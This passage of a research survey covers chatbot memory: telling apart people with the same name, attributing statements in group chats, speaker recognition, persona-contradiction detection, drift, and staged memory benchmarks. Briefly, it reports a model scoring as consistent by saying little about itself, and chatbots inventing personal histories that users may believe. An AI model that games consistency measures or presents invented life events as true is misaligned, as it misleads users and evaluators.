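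Yu and colleagues used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to choose the relation between two items in a dialogue. It reached an F1 of 58.5%. Marking the turns spoken by either member of the pair raised this to 61.2%, and giving the original version the words that expressed the relation raised its F1 to 74.9%.

The model had particular trouble with relations that have a direction. When one character told another, "you can't stay my assistant forever", it labelled the speaker as the subordinate. Pointing out the word "assistant" helped less here than with relations such as roommate, because the same word can indicate either direction of the relation. In a persona memory, this error could turn Mira's manager into someone who works for her.

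BERT is much weaker than current models, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a chatbot would do today. Relations may also be more scattered in *Friends* than in conversations with a chatbot. The show's characters already know one another and have little reason to explain who anyone is, whereas Mira has to introduce her sister at least once. After that she can say "Ana", "she" or "my sister", and the system has to connect them. The main persona datasets contain few facts about other people, so they offer few training examples of this.

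### Scoring the people a name could mean

In Deng and Sinchaisri's tests of slot keys, correct keys kept every outdated value out of the memory block, but 12.1% of blocks still contained a value belonging to someone else with the same name. All 145 errors occurred in the 223 requests where a first name could refer to more than one person.

Their assistant knows who will receive the message that the user is writing. To decide which person a first name means, it gives each candidate e a score:

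score(e) = w_p × P(e) + w_g × A(e) + w_r × 2^(−d/30)

- **Participant.** P(e) is 1 if e is taking part in the current conversation, here as the person receiving the message, and 0 otherwise.
- **Association.** A(e) is the share of the participant's links in memory that lead to e, with stronger links counting for more. If there are several participants, their shares are added.
- **Recency.** d is the number of days since the latest current fact about e, so this term halves every 30 days.

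The weights w_p and w_g are both 1, and w_r is 0.25. A second formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability(e) = exp(score(e) / T) / Σ exp(score(x) / T), summed over all candidates x

T is 0.5. A lower value would give more weight to the leading candidate. The system keeps facts about the most probable person and facts that refer to none of the candidates.

Suppose that on 1 June Mira is writing to her mother and begins, "Ana's new address is". Neither Ana is receiving the message, so P is 0 for both. If 40% of the mother's links in memory lead to Mira's sister and none to the neighbour, A is 0.4 for the sister and 0 for the neighbour. The latest fact about the sister is 73 days old, so recency adds about 0.05 to her score. The latest about the neighbour is 30 days old, which adds about 0.125. The sister's total is 0.45 and the neighbour's is 0.125, so the sister has about a 66%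 chance of being chosen. Without the mother's links, the neighbour would have a 54% chance because Mira mentioned her more recently.

The table compares this formula with simpler rules. The last column comes from a harder set of 120 requests, in which people with the same name had nearly identical facts from the same day.

| Rule | Blocks with a namesake's value | Clean blocks | Facts about third parties found | Clean blocks, harder set |
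|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity rule | 12.1% | 87.7% | 98.5% | 0% |
| Keep only facts about the participant | 0% | 99.8% | 2.0% | 100% |
| Identity formula | 3.2% | 96.7% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Drop results that score well below the best | 0.8% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 90.8% |

Keeping only facts about the participant works perfectly when the user asks about the participant, but it finds just 2.0% of the facts when the user asks about anyone else, too few to be useful in a companion chatbot. When Mira chats with her assistant, she is the only human participant, so this rule would discard nearly everything she has said about her sister.

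Dropping low-scoring results worked better than the formula on the main test. In 94 of the 145 errors, the right fact already ranked first and a namesake's fact appeared further down, so trimming the list was often enough. The formula does better when the competing facts are almost the same.

The formula would probably help Mira less than it did in these tests. In an ordinary chat, P is 0 for both Anas, so the score depends only on how closely Mira is linked to each woman and how recently she mentioned her. The formula also ignores the rest of the request. If Mira asks whether Ana's puppy has settled in and the sister has the higher score, the system will discard the fact about the puppy, even though the word "puppy" shows that Mira means the neighbour.

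Identifying the right person also doesn't help if the memory doesn't contain the answer. Deng and Sinchaisri made 60 requests for meeting rooms that nobody had mentioned, and every identity rule in the table let through another value of the requested type. In Mira's case, a question about where her neighbour works could bring back the sister's nursing job. Checking that a stored fact gave the requested detail for the right person prevented all 60 errors, but the check relied on a fixed list of six kinds of detail.

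Mistakes like these can also expose private information. If Mira asks for help with a message to her neighbour and the agent's memory has mixed up facts about the neighbour and Mira's sister, the draft could include something the sister told Mira in confidence. Deng and Sinchaisri warn that their rules only rank facts and do not control who may see them.

### When the stored names are identical

The formula needs at least two candidates. If the store has only one entry called "Ana" for two women with that name, that entry gets a probability of 100% whatever the weights are, and all the facts about both women pass through.

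Deng and Sinchaisri put all ten LoCoMo conversations into one store. Three of the conversations have a speaker called John, and the store represented all three men as "john". For questions about a speaker with a shared first name, 54.3% of memory blocks contained a fact from the conversation of another speaker with that name.

Keeping only facts about the participant lowered this only to 30.1%, presumably because the filter also matches by name and so keeps facts about every John. The filter did not reduce the number of correct facts found, but LoCoMo's questions are mostly about the speakers themselves. A version that used links between people brought in fewer lines from other conversations overall, but just as many blocks contained a fact from a namesake's conversation.

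Combining ten strangers' conversations is artificial, and the test checked only the memory blocks, not whether a chatbot would have repeated the wrong facts. Still, as in Mira's case, the errors arose because the system discarded the distinction between people when it stored facts about them.

Longer labels may not fix this. Deng and Sinchaisri's system treats two names as belonging to the same person or thing if one contains all the words of the other, so "halcyon" and "the halcyon" count as one project. If it stored the sister as "Ana" in March and the neighbour as "neighbour Ana" in May, this rule would treat them as one person.

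A safer design gives each person an arbitrary identifier, such as "person 17", and stores the name and the relationship to Mira as facts about that person. The formula would then have two candidates to compare. Each time Mira says "Ana", the system would still have to decide which identifier the new fact belongs to.

### Who said it and whom it concerns in a group

Nearly every statement in a private chat comes from the user, but in a group chat anyone can describe anyone else. *SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate fields for the source, who provides the information, and the owner, whom it concerns (called the referent here). For "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", the source is Alice and the owner is Bob. A system that keeps only the owner could record Alice's belief as the fact that Bob has agreed.

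The system first saves every message word for word with its speaker. A language model then writes short records about individuals and about the group, each linked to the messages that support it. If one member announces, "We'll go with Friday," the record lists the group as the owner and that member as the source. The model's instructions warn against recording such a decision as the speaker's personal preference.

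The search also uses the source and owner. For a question about Alice's view of Bob, the system retrieves records with Alice as the source and Bob as the owner. Storing a name helps little if the search doesn't use it. In an example from *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a user asked about a request they had made earlier, and the memory system A-Mem returned three similar posts by a more talkative colleague. Every post had its author's name attached, but the search had matched only the topic.

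Zheng and colleagues tested attribution with *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026), a set of questions about conversations in social groups. Some questions ask who said something, and others ask what one member believes or knows about another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| System | Who said it | One person's beliefs about another |
|---|---|---|
| SpeakerMem-R1 | 90.0 | 78.3 |
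| SpeakerMem-R1 with an extra search when evidence seems insufficient | 80.0 | 79.3 |
| A-Mem | 80.0 | 65.2 |
| Whole conversation | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| HippoRAG | 68.8 | 63.0 |
| Keyword search | 66.2 | 38.0 |
| Mem0 | 11.3 | 3.3 |

SpeakerMem-R1 did best on both kinds of question, but its lead depends on the version and the model. Judging by the percentages in the first column, there were about 80 questions, so it answered about eight fewer correctly with the extra search. With GPT-5.6-luna, it scored 83.8% on questions about who said something, compared with 82.5% for the model that read the whole conversation. The gap was larger on questions about beliefs, where SpeakerMem-R1 scored 80.4% and the other model 71.7%. All the systems did poorly on a small set of questions that asked for every member's position, and none scored above 18.2% with DeepSeek.

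The saved messages contributed more than the structured records. Across all SocialMemBench questions, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 54.8% without the records and to 42.6% without the messages. Zheng and colleagues did not remove the source and owner fields separately, so they did not measure how much distinguishing source from owner helps.

They also trained a small model to write the records, using a reward that gave no credit for correct text filed under the wrong person. Part of the reward depended on the person with the worst records, so good records for frequent speakers could not make up for poor ones for quiet speakers. On 305 questions, this training raised accuracy from 57.4% to 68.2%, close to the 71.5% reached when a large model wrote the records. The reward also included correct answers to questions, so the gain did not necessarily come from better attribution.

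SpeakerMem-R1 relies on an accurate list of the group's members, and Zheng and colleagues note that people with several names remain difficult. A group chat can usually supply this list, but nobody supplies one for the people Mira talks about, so the system would not be able to tell from the separate fields which Ana is the owner.

### Recognising the speaker by voice

A written message comes from a known account, but a voice assistant in a shared home has to recognise who is talking. If someone asks, "When did I originally plan to leave?", the answer depends on who is asking.

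*PERSIST* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) converts each stretch of speech into a list of numbers that represents the speaker's voice. The system compares this list with the average for each known voice. If the closest match is similar enough, it assigns the speech to that speaker and updates the average. Otherwise, it creates a new speaker. When someone asks a question, the search compares the question's content, voice and time with those of each stored remark.

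The SpokenTrace test has 1,200 questions, each following two earlier conversations and the start of a third. When a separate speech recogniser produced the transcripts, PERSIST answered 85.1% of the questions correctly. The same setup scored 61.7% with a keyword search and 58.5% with a search by meaning.

Questions about the speaker's own past accounted for much of the difference. PERSIST found all the necessary remarks among its top three results for 79.7% of these questions, compared with 25.5% for the keyword search and 17.2% for the search by meaning. When the question was who had said or done something, PERSIST and the keyword search were almost equal, at 75.9% and 74.3%, because the content was usually enough to find the remark.

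The first comparison is unfair because a search over words alone cannot identify which speaker "I" refers to. A fairer baseline would recognise the speaker and then run an ordinary text search over that person's remarks, but Lin and colleagues do not report one. Better evidence that PERSIST uses the voice comes from 397 pairs of records that differed only in the speaker's voice. PERSIST scored the record with the correct voice higher in 96.5% of the pairs.

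Making its own transcripts is faster in live conversation, but PERSIST's accuracy fell to 71.8% when it did so. About 17% of the words in these transcripts were wrong, or 42% when words assigned to the wrong speaker also counted as errors. For the separate recogniser, the rates were 5% and 7%.

All the speech in SpokenTrace is synthetic, with a distinct voice for each person. Recordings from real rooms are much harder to transcribe and attribute to the right speakers. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested systems on recordings of dinner parties and of office meetings with and without added noise. They required each system to give a person the same identity across all the recordings in a set. Their own product did best, averaging 47 errors (words that were wrong, missing or given to the wrong person) per 100 words. The next best system averaged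 55.

Two identity errors apply equally to voices and to people in a written memory. Splitting one person into two breaks up that person's history, while merging two people gives one of them the other's statements. If the assistant merged Mira's voice with a flatmate's, it could tell Mira about plans she never made.

Even perfect voice recognition identifies only the speaker. It could tell the two Anas apart if both spoke to the assistant, but when Mira mentions "Ana", the voice is Mira's whichever Ana she means. The word "you" is similarly ambiguous, because it depends on whom the speaker is addressing. *Beyond Dyadic Memory* (2026) covers this problem in VoxPolyBench, which tests memory of spoken group conversations, including who made a remark and whom it was meant for.

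## Replies that contradict the chatbot's persona or borrow the user's

A chatbot can get its own persona wrong even when the memory holds every fact about Mira correctly.

Suppose the developer's description of the chatbot includes "I have no brothers or sisters". Mira mentions that her sister is a nurse, and the chatbot replies, "My sister is a nurse too!" It has contradicted its persona by borrowing a fact about Mira. Now suppose the description doesn't mention travel. In March the chatbot tells Mira that it has never travelled, and in May it describes a holiday in Portugal. It has contradicted only its own earlier statement, so a system can catch the error only if it kept a record of that statement.

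### Why a likely reply copies the partner

A language model learns to predict, word by word, what people wrote, whether or not it would be true of the chatbot. When someone mentions a sister who is a nurse, people often reply by mentioning their own sisters, so a reply that reuses "sister" and "nurse" is likely. Only one line of the persona makes that reply wrong, and few replies in the training data depend on such a line, so a model that ignores it predicts the data almost as well.

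In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) measured how much a model copies from its input. In conversations based on Wikipedia articles, 16.0% of the short word sequences in people's replies had already appeared in the input, compared with 44.1% for a model with standard training. However, much of the model's copying was from the articles rather than from its conversation partner.

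They also gave the model a sentence and measured the perplexity of possible next sentences (lower means more likely). Contradictions averaged 12.5, and unrelated but harmless sentences averaged 36.7. When the model had to choose between the two, it picked the harmless sentence only 18% of the time. A contradiction often repeats most of the original words, which makes it easy to predict. For example, when the original sentence was about a speaker who had worked in real estate for 12 years, a near-copy with "fifteen" in place of "12" had a perplexity of 3.1, lower than the 3.9 for an accurate paraphrase.

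That model was small and old, and today's chatbots get a lot of further training. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) gives two reasons why the problem could persist despite this training. As a conversation grows, the original instructions carry less weight relative to everything said since. Training on human preferences also favours agreeable replies, such as "me too".

### Dialogue NLI and re-ranking

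Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails (implies) another, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) frames persona consistency as this task and introduces a dataset for it, Dialogue NLI.

Workers wrote a triple for each of 10,832 persona sentences in PersonaChat. A program then attached these triples to lines of dialogue that mentioned the same object or used very similar words. Fixed rules compared the sentences' triples, so nobody had to judge the sentences in pairs.

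| How the triples compare | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| They are identical | Playing in chess tournaments; liking chess | Entailment |
| The relations are independent | Owning an old car; having pets | Neutral |
| The relations are opposites | Not enjoying cooking; liking to cook | Contradiction |
| The relation is the same but the value differs | Being short; being seven feet tall | Contradiction |
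| The number differs | Three sisters; four sisters | Contradiction |

The rules produced 310,110 training pairs. Three people labelled each of the 16,500 test pairs, and at least two of them agreed with the automatic label on 12,376 pairs (75%). The training labels are probably about as noisy. The best classifier was right on 88.2% of all test pairs and 92.5% of those whose labels people had confirmed. Another classifier, trained on sentence pairs from image captions, got only 46% of the test pairs right, so general skill at inference didn't transfer well to chat.

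Welleck and colleagues used the best classifier to re-rank replies. A dialogue model proposes candidates and gives each a score, and the classifier compares every candidate with every line of the persona. A candidate that seems to contradict a line loses points:

new score = s − λ × (s₁ − s_k) × c

Here s is the candidate's original score, s₁ is the best score on the list, s_k is the k-th best, and c is the classifier's highest confidence in a contradiction, or 0 if it finds none. The team set λ to 1 and k to 10. Suppose "My sister is a nurse too!" has the best score, 0.26, the tenth candidate has 0.06, and the classifier's confidence in a contradiction is 0.9. The reply's new score is 0.26 − (0.26 − 0.06) × 0.9 = 0.08, close to the tenth candidate's.

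The test used three sets of examples, and each example had 31 candidate replies. Ten of the 31 contradicted the persona, so the error rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary chat.

| Persona facts tested | Contradictory first choice, original | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker has | 32.5% | 9.0% |
| What the speaker likes | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Personal attributes | 8.0% | 5.7% |

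The gain was smaller when people chatted with the model. In 100 conversations with each version, they marked 23% of the original model's lines as contradictory and 19% of the re-ranked model's. Adjusting for how strict each annotator was changed the figures to 25% and 16%, with overlapping margins of error.

### Contradictions across a conversation

PersonaChat's facts cover a narrow range, and chatbots also contradict themselves about things outside it. In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) asked workers to continue existing conversations so that the last line contradicted something said earlier. The resulting dataset, DECODE, has 17,713 such conversations, with the contradicted lines marked, and an equal number without contradictions. A separate test set has 764 conversations between people and chatbots.

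Their best detector pairs the latest line with each earlier line by the same speaker and keeps the highest contradiction score. It was right in 93.2% of the test conversations written by workers and 84.7% of those with chatbots. The new training data helped considerably, since the same design trained on Dialogue NLI was right in only 75.3% of the conversations with chatbots.

A detector that read the whole conversation as a single text did better on the workers' conversations (96.9%) and much worse on the chatbots' (70.0%). When Nie and colleagues deleted the earlier lines that the last one contradicted, this detector still reported a contradiction about two-thirds of the time. It had apparently learned what a worker's deliberate contradiction sounds like without finding the line it contradicted, which probably explains its worse result on the chatbots' conversations.

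They then used the pairing detector to re-rank 40 sampled replies from BlenderBot in conversations where half the original replies were contradictory. By the detector's count, contradictions fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but that result can't be trusted because the detector also chose the replies. Human judges found a smaller drop, from 31.8% to 25.6%.

### Training a model on what not to say

Re-ranking filters a model's output without changing the model, so it can't help if all the candidate replies are bad or are rewordings of one bad reply. Li and colleagues instead changed the model itself, using a method called unlikelihood training.

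Standard training raises the probability p of each word in a good reply by making −ln(p) smaller. Unlikelihood training adds examples of bad replies and, for each of their words, a penalty of −ln(1 − p). A word to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 costs 2.30, and one at 0.1 costs only 0.11, so the model learns to avoid the bad replies it is most inclined to give. The full loss is

L = L_likelihood + α × L_unlikelihood

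where α sets the weight of the penalty. The bad replies here were the contradictory pairs from Dialogue NLI.

With the penalty, the average perplexity of a contradiction rose from 12.5 to 248.9, and the model rated the harmless sentence more likely than the contradiction 78% of the time, up from 18%. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only slightly, from 11.4 to 11.9. The effect was weaker when the model was given a full conversation. There, it rated the harmless sentence more likely 70% of the time, up from 37%. Li and colleagues tested for contradictions only by measuring how likely the model rated prepared sentences, and did not count contradictions in the replies it generated.

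### What sentence pairs miss

Dialogue NLI treats two different cities, jobs or marital statuses as a contradiction regardless of dates. This includes previous professions, so a character who was a waiter and later a cook would count as contradicting itself. The earlier problem of stored facts that only seem to conflict therefore also arises when a system checks replies. Someone who says in March that they have never travelled could take a holiday in April and truthfully describe it in May. Without dates, a detector cannot tell this from a real contradiction.

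The pairing detector leaves out Mira's lines. If she asks whether the chatbot has any siblings and it answers "No", the detector gets only the word "No", which on its own doesn't conflict with "My sister is a nurse too!"

**Implied facts.** The obvious triple for that reply is about the sister's profession. The reply only implies that the chatbot has a sister, so a rule comparing "have_sibling" with "not_have" may miss it. One chatbot in the DECODE conversations described itself as a stay-at-home mother and then said that it had no children yet. Catching this requires knowing that a stay-at-home mother normally has children. Welleck and colleagues also left out every contradiction that needs more than two sentences to express.

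Contradictions are uncommon as well, which makes false alarms a serious problem. The chatbots in Nie and colleagues' 764 conversations contradicted themselves 381 times, even though some workers tried to provoke contradictions. The best detector found 74% of these contradictions, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It therefore gave about 280 correct warnings and 900 false ones, so a system that blocked every flagged reply would mostly block replies that contained no contradiction.

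Researchers still use such classifiers. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Language Model with Large-Scale Persona Data Engineering*, trained a model on personas extracted from Reddit comments and scored its replies with a classifier built on Dialogue NLI. After further training on PersonaChat, 4.1% of its replies contradicted the persona, compared with 7.0% for the older DialoGPT given the same training. The classifier mislabels 6.7% of its test pairs, so a gap of three points is hard to interpret.

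Their results also show that a model can look consistent by saying little about itself, since it then has fewer chances to contradict its persona. Without the PersonaChat training, DialoGPT contradicted the persona in only 5.6% of replies, but 86% of its replies had nothing to do with the persona. One version of the new model agreed with the persona in 33.8% of replies and contradicted it in 7.4%.

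### Taking the partner's name, role and activities

Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Am I Me or You?*, studied the borrowing error by itself. They used LIGHT, a text-based fantasy role-playing game with about 8,500 recorded conversations. Each model received both characters' names and descriptions of its own character and the place. One model playing a guest in a barn told a thief, "I am your thief!", and another playing a kitchen helper who couldn't afford meat told a hunter, "I'm just a poor hunter trying to make a living."

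Such mistakes are easy to recognise in this setting because the characters have distinct roles, such as guest and thief. In ordinary chat, both speakers could plausibly have a sister who is a nurse, so a reader can spot the error only by checking the persona.

People held 100 conversations with each model and marked every reply that showed a mistaken identity. They also rated how engaging the model was on a scale of 1 to 5. The starting point was BlenderBot, trained further on LIGHT.

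| Version | Replies with mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.45% | 35.1% | 4.04 |
| Longer input | 7.35% | 38.4% | 4.16 |
| Re-ranking | 5.56% | 34.7% | 4.14 |
| Unlikelihood training, all offending words | 10.51% | 43.0% | 3.87 |
| Also trained to identify the speaker | 10.00% | 49.0% | 4.21 |
| Extra attention to identity | 4.82% | 28.4% | 4.18 |
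| Extra attention and re-ranking | 2.23% | 14.7% | 4.24 |
| People | 1.34% | About 5% | Not rated |

The most informative failed fix was lengthening the model's input. The original model could read only the last 128 tokens, so it lost its character description after a few turns. The longer version could always read the description but did no better, so forgetting the description was not the main cause of the errors.

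The re-ranker used a classifier that predicted which of 427 characters was speaking, and it promoted replies that the classifier matched to the correct character. Re-ranking alone hardly changed the number of conversations with a mistake. "Extra attention" worked better. Before choosing each word, the model processed its input as usual, then made two further passes over a short extract containing its own character's description and the names of both characters.

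Unlikelihood training did not help in Shuster and colleagues' experiments, but this may not count against Li and colleagues' method, because the two groups applied the training differently. Li and colleagues penalised contradictions built from hand-written triples, while Shuster and colleagues penalised the words their classifier assigned to the wrong character. Many other words could have led to the same mistake, and those went unpenalised.

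The published reduction of "nearly 65%" refers to the share of replies containing a mistake, which fell from 6.45% to 2.23%. The share of conversations containing a mistake, which is closer to what a user would notice, fell by 58%, to about one in seven.

### How far current models still have the problem

Current models read far more text and follow instructions much better than BlenderBot, but they can still take on the partner's role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models negotiate as customer and seller over hotel rooms, cars and supplies, in more than 2,500 conversations. The researchers used a judge model to detect when one side began to speak for the other, such as a customer talking like the hotel. The judge's labels matched those of human reviewers 91.1% of the time.

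The rates varied widely by model. GPT-5 slipped in 2–10% of conversations, depending on the type of deal, GPT-4o in 17–58%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 64–73%. Model size didn't explain the differences, since the small open model Llama-3.1-8B slipped in only 11.5%. Letting models reason before answering lowered the average only from 37.7% to 32.8%, and more reasoning effort made no further difference. Gemini-2.5-Flash still slipped in more than 60% of conversations when the prompt told the customer to represent only the customer's interests. On average, the first slip came at about the eighth turn.

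The best remedy was to require each message to state the speaker's role in a separate field before the text, which reduced the rate to 9% among the GPT and Claude models tested. A companion chatbot could use the same field and hide it from the user. Like the extra attention in the LIGHT experiments, the field puts the speaker's identity next to the words the model is about to write.

These rates can't be applied directly to Mira's chatbot. Most slips came from models playing the customer, a role far from the helpful representative that their training emphasises. A person would also object if the chatbot started talking as the customer, whereas the other model usually carried on. Most models slipped much less often when they played doctor and patient.

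### Persona drift

A chatbot can also move away from its assigned persona gradually over a conversation, which is called persona drift. Its tone and self-description often change before it gets any fact wrong. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites Li et al. (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B, an older model, talked to itself.

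*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that separates its usual assistant character from others, and tracks movement along it in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing. They moved furthest from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The result is relevant to companion chatbots, which often discuss feelings, but a shift in internal activity is not itself a contradiction of a persona fact, such as whether the chatbot has a sister.

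*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations on long coding sessions and found drift across model families, mostly in how the models described themselves and in their tone. Summarising the conversation to save space did not reliably reset it. In one session, drift in four Anthropic models rose after a summary about as often as it fell. Most of the models were continuing another model's transcript, so the test did not show how far each would drift in its own conversations.

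### Rewarding consistency

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to stay in character by rewarding them for it. Their models played patients, students and chat partners in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. A larger model, Llama-70B, judged consistency in three ways:

- **Prompt-to-line** is the share of lines that fit the persona.
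- **Line-to-line** is the share of lines that fit every earlier line by the same speaker.
- **Q&A** is the share of questions about the persona that get the right answer from the conversation so far.

A chatbot whose persona has no siblings could mention the same invented sister in ten replies and still get a perfect line-to-line score. Results for ordinary chat suggest that something like this happens.

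| Model | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 61.9% | 99.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.1% | 90.0% | 78.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.5% | 98.4% | 79.3% |

Llama-8B almost never contradicted its own earlier lines, but more than a third of its lines did not fit the persona. A test that only searches a transcript for self-contradictions would have missed nearly all of these mismatches.

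The team then trained Llama-8B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its replies earn higher scores. Each line's score was its prompt-to-line judgement. Compared with the model before this training, scores rose by 58.5% in ordinary chat, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, and they stayed high in longer conversations.

The same kind of judgement served as both the reward and the main measure, which is also what made DECODE's re-ranking look so much better than it was. People checked the trained model too, but on only ten conversations. Human ratings are not a firm standard either, since Abdulhai and colleagues report agreement between raters as a kappa of 0.063 in the text and 0.303 in a table, both of which are low. They also acknowledge that their reward may punish reasonable change, because although it is unrealistic for a patient to be "cured" after one kind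 remark, it is also unrealistic for a patient never to improve.

Training can hold a model to a persona that a developer wrote in advance, but not to what the chatbot will tell Mira next March. The system also needs a memory of the chatbot's own statements, marked as the chatbot's so that they aren't stored as facts about the user. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency*, store dated dialogue outside the model and leave the model unchanged, so a developer can replace it without losing the character's past. When they turned off the search through earlier dialogue, accuracy on questions about recent exchanges fell from 100% to 66.7%. This was a small test of recall and did not count contradictions, but a chatbot that can't find its earlier statement that it has never travelled is likely to contradict it.

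Models newer than BlenderBot clearly still make this error. But none of these experiments measured the contradiction rate of a leading model of late 2026 chatting with one person over months, so we don't know how often someone like Mira would now encounter it.

### Should a chatbot have an invented past?

Every method so far treats the written persona as the truth. A chatbot that mentions a sister fails if its persona has none and passes if the developer wrote one in, though the sister doesn't exist in either case. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) classes claims of childhood memories, life events and family ties as human-like behaviours that researchers can count, whether or not the claims are consistent.

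One argument for giving a chatbot an invented history is that people may enjoy the conversation more. Shuster and colleagues describe exchanging stories as a fundamental part of human conversation, and their best identity-keeping models scored higher for engagingness than the original. An invented history deceives nobody in a game or when the user has asked for a character. Developers can also test the chatbot's replies against a written history. Without one, a model may still invent its own. This would follow from an argument, summarised in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, that the "assistant" is itself a vaguely defined fictional character whose gaps the model fills with patterns from its training.

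That last argument supports having a definite persona, but the persona could be that of a program with no family. The case against inventing personal details is that some users will believe them, and consistency makes this worse. A sister who stays a nurse in Leeds for a year is much more convincing than one who changes jobs every week.

Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026), in *CompanionSim*, list help in judging how far to trust a system among the possible benefits of human-like design, and emotional dependence, damage to human relationships and delusional episodes among its hazards. They note that standard disclaimers often have little effect. Their experiments cast doubt on whether people want such behaviour. They generated 2,240 conversations in which a chatbot either showed one of 15 behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming emotions or a body, or behaved neutrally. In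 samples of 628 people in the United States and 3,646 in four countries, readers liked and trusted the chatbot less when it acted as a companion. But they were reading conversations they had not taken part in, and someone who has talked to a companion for months might feel differently. The overall result also combines many behaviours.

Users also have few ways to check what a chatbot tells them about itself. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) ran a companion called Lita for about a month with nine colleagues, then compared its self-descriptions with its records. Lita was supposed to build up a picture of each user and an account of how it was itself changing. A programming error kept both from ever reinforcing an earlier observation, because the matching step relied on spaces between words, which the Japanese entries lacked. Only one of the nine agreed that Lita was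 changing and growing through its conversations, so most were rightly sceptical. Yet they rated its understanding of their interests at the middle of the scale, although its memory store had discarded 73.6% of its observations. Lita's developers could at least check these claims against its records, whereas no record could support a chatbot's claim to have taken a holiday in Portugal.

For a general companion like Mira's, the better default is a persona with a steady manner and no life events. Opinions are a harder case. A chatbot can reasonably prefer one novel to another, but "I dislike the sea" suggests that it has been to the sea. If Mira asks for a fictional character, the system can write a history for it, keep the character consistent with that history, and mark every entry as fiction. Outside the story, the chatbot should answer truthfully if she asks whether any of it happened. When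 she mentions that her sister is a nurse, it can ask how long Ana has been nursing without claiming to have a sister itself.

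## Finding the stage at which an error enters

Mira has told a chatbot that her sister Ana moved to York in March. When Mira asks in June for ideas for a weekend at Ana's, the chatbot recommends restaurants in Leeds. The error could have entered at any of four points after Mira mentioned the move.

| What went wrong | What the memory holds in June | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| The system never extracted the move | Leeds, marked as current | Leeds |
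| The system stored York but left Leeds unchanged | Leeds and York, both marked as current | Leeds, or both cities |
| The search missed the right entry | York as current, and an older entry that Ana was a nurse in Leeds on 3 March | Only the entry about her job |
| The model ignored the right entry | York as current, and the older entry about her job | Both entries |

Each fault needs a different fix. A better extraction prompt won't help if York is already in the memory, and a stronger model can't use York if York isn't in its input. A developer who had saved the memory and the memory block from that moment could find the fault in a few minutes, but most tests score only the final answer.

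A correct answer can also hide a fault. If the block contains both cities and the model happens to choose York, the test counts the answer as correct, but the next reply may use Leeds.

### How HaluMem separates the stages

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) scores extraction, updating and answering separately. It first appeared in November 2025, and the figures here come from the January 2026 revision.

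It has 20 simulated users. A program drafted each user's profile from a short description in a public collection, and GPT-4o checked and refined the draft. The profile contained stable facts such as a birth date, changeable ones such as job and health, and six to eight preferences. The program then scripted career events that brought new jobs, illnesses and relationships, and smaller events that changed the preferences. For example, one user, Martin Mark, prefers Labradors until he spends time with a friend's Golden Retriever.

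Language models turned each event into a conversation and a list of the facts that a memory should hold afterwards. Because the events were scripted first, the researchers knew which facts should be new or changed after every session, so they could test each system then instead of waiting until the end.

HaluMem-Medium has 3,467 questions and 14,948 facts, 3,122 of which are updates. Each user's history has about 69 sessions and 160,000 tokens. HaluMem-Long adds unrelated exchanges, mainly general-knowledge questions and maths problems, which bring each history to about a million tokens. Eight people checked 700 of the Medium sessions and judged 95.7% of the facts and questions correct.

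The simulated users are unusually explicit. Martin tells his assistant about "my current role as a director at Huaxin Consulting", where most people would say "work". Some of the updates change very little. In one published example, the old fact is that Martin is considering a new career because his job affects his health, and the new one specifies his mental health. A system loses as much credit for missing this update as for missing a move to another city.

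GPT-4o scores each stage. For extraction, it compares the system's new entries with the expected facts. For updating, it looks for the new version of each changed fact among the ten most relevant entries in memory. For answering, it receives the question with 20 retrieved entries, writes a reply, and then marks that reply as correct, wrong or incomplete.

The stages are therefore not fully separate. An update counts as missed if the system stores it but the search doesn't return it among the ten entries. The answering score also combines retrieval with use, so it can't distinguish the last two rows of the table about Ana.

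### Results for six memory systems

These HaluMem-Medium results are percentages. "Unconfirmed statements" are false details that the assistant mentioned in conversation and the user never confirmed. Zep has no function for listing the entries from one session, so the researchers could not score its extraction.

| System | Expected facts extracted | Updates correct | Updates wrong | Updates missed | Questions correct | Unconfirmed statements kept out |
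|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 62.1 | 0.42 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 44.9 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 24.5 | 0.26 | 75.2 | 54.7 | 55.7 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 0.45 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 56.8 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 16.4 | 1.15 | 82.5 | 54.1 | 51.8 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 5.2 | 0.55 | 94.3 | 35.3 | 80.8 |
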